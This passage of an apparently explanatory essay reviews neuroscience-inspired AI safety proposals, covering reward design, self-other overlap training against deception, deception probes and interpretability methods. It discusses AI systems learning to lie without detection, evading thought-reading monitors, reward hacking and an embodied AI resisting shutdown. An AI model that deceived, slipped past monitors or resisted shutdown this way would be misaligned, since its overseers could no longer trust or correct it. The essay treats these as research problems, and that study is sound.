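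Brain scans complicate the idea of a missing part. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men videos of hands touching lovingly or painfully. While watching, the offenders had less activity than the other men in brain regions that were active when they felt such touches themselves. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers asked both groups to try to feel what the people in the videos felt. The offenders could apparently simulate another person's feelings but did not do so spontaneously. In Byrnes's terms, the fault might lie in what triggers the simulation rather than in the reward that follows.

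Psychopathy is also a poor model for an AI without social drives. Many people with psychopathy learn badly from punishment and act on impulse. They still have ordinary human needs, and their plans have to succeed among people as capable as they are. Most research subjects are prisoners, who may differ from people with the condition who were never caught. The evidence supports the claim that knowing what is right does not make a person want to do it, but it cannot show how an AI with no human drives would behave.

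### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what to reward and the rest on how to maximise it. To show why choosing what to reward is difficult, he compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. A program can penalise only the lies it detects, so the two rules are the same in practice, even though the first sounds much better. Under either rule, a capable learner would be better off learning to lie without being detected.

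*Reward Function Design*, his companion post, calls such rewards "behaviorist" because they depend only on actions and the state of the world. He argues that human social rewards also depend on thoughts. For example, a man who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased then, although nothing around him has changed. Someone tempted to lie may imagine a friend finding out and feel ashamed, so the penalty comes even if the lie would have succeeded.

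The reward itself also has to generalise. If a person felt bad only while a spider was in view, closing their eyes would stop the feeling just as effectively as leaving the room. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this because its learned predictors feed into the innate circuits, so the belief that a spider is near triggers negative reward even when the spider is out of sight.

Developers might imitate this with a tool that reads an AI's internal activity and reduces the reward when the AI considers deceiving someone. But training would then favour ways of planning deception that the tool doesn't recognise. A tool that keeps learning might keep up with the AI, but Byrnes sees a dilemma. He argues that if the reward keeps updating the AI's motives, the AI will eventually exploit mistakes in the reward, but if the updates stop, the motives may lose their intended meaning as the AI learns new concepts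 and the world changes.

In July 2026, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considered what would happen if developers solved the wiring problem and gave an AGI two social rewards, sympathy and approval. Sympathy alone might lead the AGI to keep everyone on heroin drips, because it would want people to feel pleasure whatever else they valued. The approval reward could restrain it, because people disapprove of being drugged, but an AGI powerful enough to change minds could get approval by brainwashing people. The AGI would also need a suitable idea of who counts, so that it didn't ignore some people or divert resources to the welfare of teddy bears.

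Byrnes hopes that pride could motivate an AGI to be honest. People can want to be honest even when nobody could find out, and may care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they cannot brainwash. He distinguishes two ways of acquiring such pride. Someone may become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and comes to admire others who do. The first way could teach an AGI merely to seem honest, since seeming honest wins approval. Byrnes prefers the second, and suggests starting from a strong dislike of being confused, which he thinks is where his own scruples about honesty came from. He admits the plan is convoluted and expects it to fail, but he likes the alternatives even less.

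His argument that the two rewards can be balanced is also weak. He reasons that if sympathy does nothing when very faint and overwhelms everything when very strong, some setting in between must make it matter without letting it take over. Such a setting may exist, but nothing guarantees that it produces good behaviour or remains right as the AGI becomes more capable.

This matters most if future AI systems get their motives mainly from reinforcement learning. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that today's language models are easy to make helpful because they learned by imitating people, and that their successors will not be easy to make helpful. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, predicts callous superintelligence unless somebody invents new techniques. This is a forecast about engineering, and the neuroscience does not establish it. A reader of the 2025 post argued that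 reward design already matters, because reinforcement learning selects which of the behaviours learned from text a language model actually shows.

### Self-other overlap

Researchers at the company AE Studio have tried a much simpler idea, drawn from studies of empathy, on existing models. Tania Singer and colleagues (2004) scanned 16 women while either they or their partners received painful shocks, and found that some of the same brain regions were active in both cases. Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2018) reported that people who had donated a kidney to a stranger showed more of this overlap than other people. Both studies used fMRI, so two separate groups of cells in one region could have looked like a single group.

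Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) applied the idea in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They gave a language model pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else, and recorded the activations at a chosen layer. The loss was the average squared difference between the two:

loss = mean of (self activation − other activation)²

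If two units have activations of 0.8 and 0.2 for the "self" prompt and 0.2 and 0.6 for the "other" prompt, the squared differences are 0.36 and 0.16, and the loss is their mean, 0.26. Fine-tuning changed the model to reduce this loss, which had no term for honesty.

The main test was a story in which a burglar called Bob wants to steal something valuable. The model is told which of two rooms holds an expensive object and which holds a cheap one, and has to tell Bob where to go. The researchers counted sending him to the room with the cheap object as deception.

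| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

General ability did not measurably decline in the smallest model and fell slightly in the others. The team also tested variations on the burglar story and two new stories, about a treasure hunt and an escape room. The effect carried over to these better in the larger models than in the smallest. In a simple simulated world where one agent could mislead another about the location of a goal, agents trained for overlap behaved less deceptively.

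These large changes from a small intervention can be explained without any concern for Bob. A model that had partly stopped distinguishing Bob from itself might treat "Which room should Bob go to?" as "Which room would I want?" It would then choose the room with the expensive object, which is also the honest answer. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a story in which they lead to different answers. For example, the model could play a character who loves nuts and advise a man who is allergic to them on which of two boxes to open. A model that had confused the man with itself would send him to the box with the nuts. The team checked that its models could still tell what another person knew from what they themselves knew, which rules out complete confusion but not partial confusion.

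The burglar story is also an odd test of good character, since most people would mislead a burglar and think it right. A model that helps him has become more honest but arguably less useful to its owner. A change in answers to short prompts is also weak evidence about motives, which would show in what a model does over a long task when deception is advantageous. As with brain recordings, the method has to work better than a simpler alternative, in this case training directly on honest answers.

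Byrnes's account of the brain gives a further reason for caution. A learner rewarded only for its own outcomes will eventually learn to tell itself apart from others, however similar they looked at first, so later training that rewarded a model for its own success could undo the overlap between self and other. In his circuit, a separate signal marks when a feeling belongs to someone else, and the predictor stops learning at those moments so that it does not learn the distinction and lose the response.

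### Machines with bodily needs

An agent that treats others as it treats itself helps them only if it has a welfare of its own to care about. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with vulnerable bodies that they must keep in working order. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore, Nicco Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, developed this into a proposal for artificial empathy. They warned that an AI that could work out people's feelings without sharing them would resemble a psychopath. They wanted robots to learn to protect their own bodies first, then use the same system to respond to harm to others.

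Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested a small version of this idea in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). Their simulated agents earned rewards for keeping an internal quantity, such as energy, near a target. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's energy level. In another, the partner's level also affected the agent's own well-being. Across three simple environments, agents helped only when their well-being was coupled in this way, and not when they could merely observe that their partner was starving.

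An invented example shows why. Suppose an agent's discomfort is the square of its energy shortage, and that the agent is 2 units short while its partner is 7 short. Giving away one unit of food raises the agent's own discomfort from 4 to 9, so an agent affected only by its own discomfort keeps the food. If half of the partner's discomfort is added to the agent's own, the total starts at 4 + 24.5 = 28.5, and giving one unit lowers it to 9 + 18 = 27. Giving a second would raise it to 16 + 12.5 = 28.5, so the agent stops after one. The strength of this coupling, here one half, determines how much the agent shares, and a designer has to choose it.

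The result is close to what the designers built in, since an agent that suffers when its partner does will reduce that suffering if it can. It is more useful as evidence that observation alone is not enough. The approach also has a serious drawback for safety, because an AI that needs to keep its body working has a reason to resist being switched off, which many safety researchers want to avoid. If the AI's needs came with real feelings, the designers would also have created something that can suffer.

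A coupled agent might also find it easier to escape from its partner's distress than to relieve it. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1981) tested whether people do this. Forty-four women watched another woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some could leave after seeing two shocks, while others had to watch all ten unless they took her place. Among women led to believe that Elaine was unlike them, 64% offered to help if they had to keep watching, but only 18% did if they could leave. Among those led to believe she was like them, the figures were 82% and 91%, so being able to leave made no clear difference. Each group had only 11 women, but the same design would work for testing Yoshida and Man's agents.

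## Giving AI the built-in assumptions of humans and animals

An agent that cares about people can still harm them if it misunderstands what they want. Instructions are never complete, so a listener has to fill the gaps with assumptions, and a learner has to do the same with gaps in its data. The numbers 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16 if each number doubles, or with 14 if the steps grow by two. An inductive bias is a built-in assumption that makes a learner prefer one such generalisation to another.

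Mineault and colleagues think human inductive biases help keep people safe. For example, knowing that objects still exist when out of sight makes it easier to explore without accidents. Their roadmap describes two ways of giving AI similar biases. Engineers could build models of human thought from parts they can check separately, or train AI on tasks in roughly the order that animals evolved to solve them. Some early results are encouraging, but general-purpose AI systems have since caught up on puzzles that the roadmap used to show why human biases are needed.

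### Working out what a request means

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant to "get rid of" last year's files. She may want them deleted, or she may only want them moved out of her way. Bayes' rule combines how likely each wish was beforehand with how likely she would be to use those words if she had it:

P(wish | words) ∝ P(words | wish) × P(wish)

The numbers in the table are invented. The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.32.

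| Her wish | Probability beforehand | Chance of saying "get rid of" | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the files | 70% | 20% | 0.14 | 44% |
| Delete the files | 30% | 60% | 0.18 | 56% |

She now more likely wants the files deleted than moved, but the assistant should not delete them. Suppose deleting files she needs does 100 units of harm, and moving files she wanted deleted does 1. Deleting then has an expected harm of 0.44 × 100 = 44, and moving has an expected harm of 0.56 × 1 = 0.56. If asking her would do only 0.3 units of harm in lost time, the assistant should ask.

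If the assistant deletes the files anyway, its engineers can look for the faulty number. They can compare the 70% with what users usually want and the 20% and 60% with how people use the phrase, and check whether the penalties were sensible. In an ordinary language model, any such assumptions are spread across billions of connections. Somebody still has to supply the assumptions in the explicit version, though. The 20% and 60% describe how her wishes turn into words, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that her behaviour alone cannot fully determine such a description.

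### Programs with separate parts

Researchers write models like this as probabilistic programs, which contain random choices. The program above can be run forwards to pick a wish and then words to express it, or backwards to calculate which wish probably led to given words. Cognitive scientists first developed general languages for such programs as candidates for a "language of thought".

A cognitive architecture is a theory of how the parts of a mind work together. Mineault and colleagues want to build one from modules for perception, mental simulation, planning, memory and other functions. A household robot might use perception to estimate how far a glass is from the edge of a table, simulation to predict what happens if somebody bumps the table, and planning to decide whether to move the glass. Engineers could test each module separately and add safety limits where one passes information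 to the next.

Testing each module separately doesn't guarantee that the whole robot is safe. The perception module might pass its test because its estimates are always accurate to within 2 centimetres, and the planning module might pass because it never drops a glass when the estimates are accurate to within 1 centimetre. The robot could still drop a glass when an estimate is off by between 1 and 2 centimetres. Engineers also have to check that each module's output meets the conditions under which the next module was tested.

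The bigger obstacle has been the labour of building cognitive architectures, most of which experts have made by hand over many years. Each explains only a few psychological phenomena. Exact Bayesian calculations also become impractical as models grow, since a model with 30 unknown yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible combinations. Mineault and colleagues start from resource rationality, the theory that people make the best use they can of limited time and computing power. Designers would then need good approximations as well as good assumptions, and finding the approximations has also required experts.

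### Three models trained on the same data

Mineault and colleagues propose to replace much of this labour with machine learning. Instead of writing down human biases, researchers would collect human behaviour on many tasks and train three models on it:

1. A **behavioural model** would predict what people do in a given task. In the example, it would predict how often people who want their files moved say "get rid of".
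2. A **cognitive model** would take the task and the behaviour and write a readable probabilistic program that explains them, such as the one behind the table.
3. An **inference model** would run such programs quickly, and reach approximately the right answer with human-like effort.

The behavioural model would let researchers try out explanations without running a new experiment each time. The cognitive model matters most for assurance because its output is a program that people can read. To train it, Mineault and colleagues would also use people's written reasoning and measurements such as eye movements. They want experiments in which the rules change partway through, because most psychology tasks keep the same rules and so reveal little about how people handle surprises.

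Their plan brings back some of the opacity it is meant to remove. They want the programs to use large language models as components, so a language model might supply the 20% and 60%. Nobody could then inspect how it arrived at those numbers, but engineers could still compare them with what people say.

### Centaur and its tests

The most ambitious behavioural model so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, covering 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, on the transcripts. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on a single chip.

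The team scored Centaur by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual response, so lower scores are better. They compared it with specialised models from psychology and with Llama without the extra training.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
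| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44), compared with 56% for Llama. Among the familiar experiments for which the team had built a specialised model, Centaur beat that model in all but one. The gambling result is less dramatic than it looks, because the team had fitted the specialised model to a two-option task, while Centaur had trained on tasks with two options and tasks with more than three. In logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur gave people's actual answers a probability of only about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

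Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play a gambling task by itself, with its previous choices fed back as input. It scored 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In a game about predicting other players, it predicted human choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's choices with only 35%. People in the original study also predicted human players better than the artificial one. Centaur's internal activity predicted fMRI recordings of people doing a decision task better than Llama's did. For recordings of people reading sentences, the improvement over Llama was barely significant.

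### Prediction and mechanism

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that similar behaviour implies similar mechanisms. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is also about the limits of prediction as explanation in cognitive science.

The objection is strong, because Centaur could predict people's choices without working as they do, just as an accurate digital twin need not work like the cortex it predicts. In the main tests, Centaur received the person's earlier choices along with the task. If somebody has chosen the left-hand option nine times in a row, she will probably choose it again, whatever her reasons. One check is to keep the earlier choices but change the instructions so that the aim is to lose points. If the model takes the goal into account rather than just continuing the pattern, its prediction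 should change. Centaur's success at playing by itself is better evidence than its predictions, but it still doesn't identify the mechanism.

If Centaur relies on such patterns, it could mislead a developer who uses it to simulate how users will react to a new product. Its training data also come mostly from Western, educated populations and concentrate on learning and decision-making.

Centaur can still help researchers find readable explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. When researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices, it suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit for which lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then examined choices that Centaur predicted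 correctly but the rule did not, and found that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer positive ratings if a better expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which was still easy to understand and scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur. The researchers did this last step by hand, but the proposed cognitive model would have to do it automatically for much harder tasks.

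### Reusable parts and lasting memories

Rao and colleagues also want a system with separate parts, but they start from the anatomy of the brain rather than from psychology experiments. They argue for separating prediction from action partly because the predictive model can be reused. A model of how a kitchen works is equally useful for cooking and cleaning, so a robot with a new task would need to learn only a new way of choosing actions. The separation could also help engineers find the cause of an accident. If the robot pushed a glass and it fell, the fault would lie in its choice of action if it had predicted the fall, or in its model of the world if it had expected the glass to stay put.

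The same reuse applies to smaller parts, which Rao and colleagues call compositional structure. Suppose a building has nine rooms, each with 25 squares of floor and one of two layouts. A robot that learned each room separately would have to learn 225 squares, while one that assumed rooms could repeat would need to learn only 50, plus which layout each room has. The higher levels of the proposed system would store the plan of the building, and the lower levels would handle movement within a room.

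Rao and colleagues argue for giving language models episodic memory because these models hold recent text in one long, flat buffer and often miss information in the middle. Systems that look things up in a database can retrieve old information, but Rao and colleagues also want a model to record surprising events and replay them in new combinations during an offline "sleep" phase. This would let the model keep learning after release, but it would also make assurance harder, because the model would keep changing after its developers had tested it.

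The article gives reasons to build such a system and describes some smaller models in which the principles worked. But it is a perspective without new experiments, so it provides no evidence yet that the full design is safer than a language model.

### A curriculum in the order of evolution

Anthony Zador, who contributed the roadmap's section on evolution, would copy the process that produced the brain rather than the brain's finished parts. He points out that animals have been evolving for about 500 million years and modern humans for less than one million. Abstract reasoning therefore came in the last 0.2% of that time, after animals had become good at perceiving, moving and planning.

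Zador thinks AI makes "alien errors" because developers skip those earlier stages. A standard example is an image classifier labeling a cow on a sandy background as a camel. The background is a useful clue in a photo collection, but an animal that relied on it would miss a predator in an unusual place. Zador would train AI systems to track moving objects against changing backgrounds before teaching them to name what they see. Later stages would add several senses at once, predators and prey, cooperation, and finally tool use. One possible guide he mentions is Max Bennett's sequence of five breakthroughs: steering, learning by trial and error, mental simulation, understanding other minds, and language.

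He also hopes for "AI domestication". Dogs learn to read human signals partly because dogs and humans, as social mammals, share brain circuits for emotion and social life. An AI system that had gone through similar stages might share enough with people to be tamed in the same way. But shared circuits do not guarantee this, since zebras are also social mammals and nobody has domesticated them successfully.

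In the stage with predators and prey, agents could also learn to survive by hiding, bluffing and escaping capture, which would make them harder to supervise. Zador expects such pressures to teach agents to balance conflicting needs, as a thirsty zebra does at a waterhole full of crocodiles. This ability is valuable, but the zebra balances only its own interests.

### Squeezing a network through a genome

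Zador's other proposal is to copy the genomic bottleneck, the mismatch between the small genome and the large brain it has to build. The roadmap puts the information in the brain's wiring at up to 10¹⁵ bits and the genome at about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each nucleotide is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits, which gives the genome about 6 × 10⁹ bits. The wiring therefore contains up to about 170,000 times as much information, a difference of about five orders of magnitude rather than the six or more stated in the roadmap. The argument still holds, because the genome is too small to list every connection and must contain general rules for wiring.

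Not every animal has this bottleneck. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the worm *C. elegans* has a genome of up to 2 × 10⁸ bits and a wiring diagram of at most about 90,000 bits, not counting the strength of each connection. The genome could store the whole diagram about 2,000 times.

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether forcing a network through a bottleneck makes it better. They gave every neuron in a large network a label made of ones and zeros. A much smaller network, the "genome", received the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Training repeated three steps:

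1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the genome to reproduce the large network's connections.
3. Rebuild the large network from the genome and start again.

The question was how well a rebuilt network performed before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% correct (98% when fully trained) |
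| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% correct |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 92 times | 76% correct (89% when fully trained) |
| The video game BeamRider | About 3,500 times | Almost as good as when fully trained |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9 times | Close to its final level |

A few simple rules can thus produce a network that works from "birth". The network started at a higher level but then improved at the usual rate. A network rebuilt from a genome for digits learned to classify clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. With CIFAR-10, the genome's version of the early layers helped a new network learn to read house numbers, and helped more than copying the original layers did, but its version of the last two layers slowed learning.

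The cheetah experiment is the most relevant to safety. Agents trained in the ordinary way often moved forward in odd ways, such as tumbling or sliding on their backs, which the team regarded as reward hacking. Agents rebuilt from a genome ran normally. They also adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, because the other agents' tricks no longer worked.

Zador concludes that compression filters out alien errors, since a small genome has no room for strange special cases. This holds only if the intended behaviour is simpler than the error, as it apparently was for the cheetah. In CoinRun, however, "go to the end of the level" is at least as simple as "go to the coin", and "sand means camel" is simpler than any good description of a camel. Compression could therefore make these errors more likely. Researchers could test this by compressing agents trained on CoinRun and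 counting how many go for the coin when it is moved.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) combined a bottleneck with a curriculum. In one task, a network read a stream of ones and zeros and reported whether the last two digits contained an odd number of ones, then the last three, and so on up to 40. Each time it succeeded, the researchers added a copy of the same module, with 20 to 80 neurons, and trained new connections from the previous module. With 80 neurons per module, the network had about 243,000 of these connections by the end. A small genome network generated the connections instead, and its size hardly grew as the task got longer.

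In networks with small modules, the generated connections also withstood random damage better than directly trained ones. Robustness to damage is different from robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Both kinds of network followed the same curriculum, so the comparison does not show whether a curriculum helps.

### Who supplies the guidance

Zador illustrates the value of a curriculum with a tree that branches in two at every step and has the solution at one of its end points. With 20 steps, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, paths to try. If a reliable signal marked the correct branch at every fork, the search would take 20 steps. A curriculum falls between these extremes by providing, for example, four waypoints along the correct path. These divide it into five stretches of four steps, each with 2⁴ = 16 possible paths, so the search needs at most 5 × 16 = 80 tries.

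Waypoints shorten the search because whoever sets them supplies information. Only one of 16 partial paths reaches each waypoint, so setting one effectively makes four of the 20 choices, and setting four makes 16. If a waypoint is in the wrong place, the search will continue down a branch that doesn't contain the solution. The figure of a million paths also overstates the difficulty of learning without a curriculum, because gradient descent does not search blindly.

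Zador's answer is that evolutionary history supplies the waypoints. It shows roughly the order in which abilities appeared, but "can learn by trial and error" is a much looser test than one that only one path in 16 can pass. Rats, crocodiles and game-playing programs all pass it. The same early stages also led to many animals that nobody would want as a model for AI. Designers would therefore have to choose the training environments and decide what counts as success at each stage. They would still face the specification problem, but in smaller pieces that may well be easier to get right. To find out, researchers could train one agent on the stages in evolutionary order and another on the same tasks in random order, then compare their mistakes.

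### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly tried to program in their own understanding of the problem. This helped at first, but search and learning, which are general methods that could use more computing power, eventually did better. He recommended building in only the methods that let a system discover things for itself.

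Handwritten modules for perception and planning are a clear example of what Sutton warned against. The three proposed models fit his advice better, because they would learn human biases from data, and collecting more data is easier than writing more rules. The genomic bottleneck is also a general method, unlike a fixed sequence of stages inspired by animals. A larger system might do better by finding its own sequence.

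However, Sutton's argument is about performance, and a less capable system could still be the better choice if people can check it. A hospital might prefer an assistant that shows its assumptions to one that is right slightly more often. The main danger for the modular approach is that the performance gap grows until few developers will accept it.

### What the ARC scores leave of the argument

ARC is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Mineault and colleagues cited it as a task on which language models had not reached human level, even with enormous amounts of computing power, and recommended creating more tasks like it. They took a large gap between human and AI performance as a sign that people were relying on human inductive biases.

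The gap on the original puzzles has closed. *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports a verified score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model of that name. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* gives 98% for Google's model, at $0.52 per puzzle. Rao and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that models that reason step by step did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, but scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, have since risen quickly.

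ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.50% on the foundation's unpublished semi-private set, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the games, which is the fair comparison with other models. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

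These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI needs hand-coded human biases or an evolutionary curriculum to solve unfamiliar puzzles. They fit Sutton's prediction much better. The gap between Astra's two scores gives some support to Rao and colleagues' emphasis on memory, since better handling of past information apparently led to a large improvement. But OpenAI's engineers achieved that improvement without a model of the hippocampus.

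The argument from efficiency still partly holds. A person solves these puzzles after far less experience than a large model receives in training, and the $0.52 does not include the cost of that training. Human biases might still help AI systems learn from less experience, which would matter for robots and other systems that cannot practise millions of times.

The argument from predictable errors still holds too, because a score doesn't show which puzzles a system gets wrong. Suppose two systems each fail 2 puzzles in 100. One fails the two that people find hardest, and the other fails two that a child could solve. A supervisor can guess where the first will need help but has no idea where to check the second. For safety, researchers would learn more from comparing the mistakes of people and AI systems than from looking for another test on which people are still ahead.

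## Inspecting AI systems with the methods of neuroscience

A supervisor can know which mistakes a system makes without knowing why. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and its practitioners sometimes call it the neuroscience of artificial networks. It matters for assurance because behavioural tests can find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. Inspecting a model's internals might also distinguish a model that lacks the correct answer from one that contains it but gives a deceptive answer.

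AI researchers have much better access to the systems they study than neuroscientists do. They can read every weight and activation without noise, run the same input as often as they like, and change any unit and then restore it. Many neuroscience methods exist to cope with noisy recordings from a small part of a brain, so AI researchers have little use for them. Methods for finding out what a part of a network does are more relevant, and neuroscientists have already discovered many of the ways these methods can mislead.

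### Single neurons and populations

David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) distinguish two views of how brains compute. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, researchers explain a brain by what each neuron responds to and how it connects to others. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, they explain it by patterns of activity across many neurons. One neuron can take part in many patterns, so its responses may look jumbled.

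Interpretability researchers began by studying single units. Nick Cammarata and colleagues found units in an image classifier that each responded to curves at a particular angle. They traced the connections that produced this response, then set similar connections by hand, and the handmade units behaved much like the trained ones. But another unit in the same classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Most units in language models similarly respond to unrelated things. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% of units have a single clear meaning, depending on the model and the criterion.

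The usual explanation is superposition. A network that needs to represent more concepts than it has units can store each concept as a pattern across many units and let the patterns overlap. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are active at once. If this explanation is right, researchers need to find the patterns, because examining units one by one will not be enough.

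### Tuning curves and what they leave out

Researchers measure a neuron's tuning by varying the stimulus and recording the response, as Hubel and Wiesel did with bars of light at different angles. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) showed pictures to eight patients with electrodes in their brains. Of the 993 units they recorded, 51 responded to different pictures of one particular person, animal, object or landmark. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

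Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated a similar search in the language model GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 the passages that activated a unit most, asked it to describe what the unit responded to, and scored the description by how well it predicted the unit's activity on other text. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 units (about 0.3%) received a description scoring at least 0.8 out of 1.

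A tuning curve covers only the stimuli the experimenter tried. Quiroga's group later estimated that a cell like the Halle Berry one probably responds to between 50 and 150 different people or things, most of which were not among the pictures. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in the language model BERT. The sentences that activated a unit most strongly suggested one meaning in one collection of text and a different meaning in another.

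### Lesions and ablation

In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could still learn new motor skills, which suggested that the two kinds of memory depend on different structures. AI researchers use a similar method, called ablation, when they set a unit's activity to zero or to its average and observe what the model can no longer do.

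Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues (2022) used ablation to study how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another. Three of these heads seemed to copy the right name into the answer. But when the team removed all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name instead. A researcher who had tried only this ablation could have concluded that the three heads did almost nothing.

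Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that briefly silencing the motor cortex of rats disrupted a movement the rats had practised, although rats could still perform it after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden silencing had apparently disturbed other regions that control the movement. Ablating part of an artificial network may likewise impair its performance because the remaining parts receive activity unlike any they received in training.

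### Stimulation and steering

Researchers can also add activity instead of removing it. C. Daniel Salzman and colleagues (1990) passed a weak current through groups of neurons in monkeys that responded to movement in one direction, and the monkeys more often reported seeing movement that way. In activation steering, researchers add a pattern *v* to a model's activity *h*:

*h* + α*v*

Here α sets the strength. A simple way to find *v* is to take the model's average activity on text with some quality, such as flattery, and subtract its average activity on text without it.

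Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised the pattern to ten times its usual maximum strength, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern can control the model's output, but it is weaker evidence about the pattern's normal role, since the pattern never gets that strong on its own.

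### Decoding and probes

Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong (2005) used fMRI scans of people's visual cortex to work out which of several striped patterns each person was looking at. The AI equivalent is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict, for example, whether a statement is true.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they set the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their tests. The team still considered the probes too unreliable to serve as a defence. Like the EEG detector of a robot's mistakes, a probe would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. At a rate of one deceptive answer in 10,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms for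 each correct one.

A probe can also learn the answer by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations, and one type of probe, a small neural network, got about 97% right. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. The same kind of probe got about 93% of those right, because it could memorise which label went with which word. A linear probe did equally well on parts of speech but got only about 71% of the random labels right, so its success is better evidence about the model.

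### Functional localisers

People's brains differ in shape, so neuroscientists often find a region by what it does. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2010) had people read sentences and lists of made-up words in a scanner, and picked out the voxels that responded more to the sentences. They could then test this language network with other tasks.

In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute and colleagues applied the same contrast to 18 language models. Removing the small fraction of units most selective for sentences badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, whereas removing the same number of random units did not. The selected units also predicted activity in the human language network better than random ones did. The team looked for similar groups of units for reasoning and for understanding other people, but found them in only some models.

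A localiser always selects some units. Even if all 100,000 units in a model responded at random, the "most selective" 1% would be 1,000 units. Researchers can rule out chance by checking that the same units rank highest with new sentences. Removing random units is also a rather weak control, since units chosen for responding strongly to sentences may simply be more active than most. A better control would be to remove units that are just as active but respond equally to both kinds of text.

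### Sparse coding

The method that interpretability owes most directly to neuroscience came from an attempt to explain V1. Olshausen and Field (1996) asked why neurons there respond to short stripes. They supposed that the brain describes each picture with as few active neurons as it can, and wrote a program that looked for such descriptions by minimising

‖*x* − *Da*‖² + λ‖*a*‖₁

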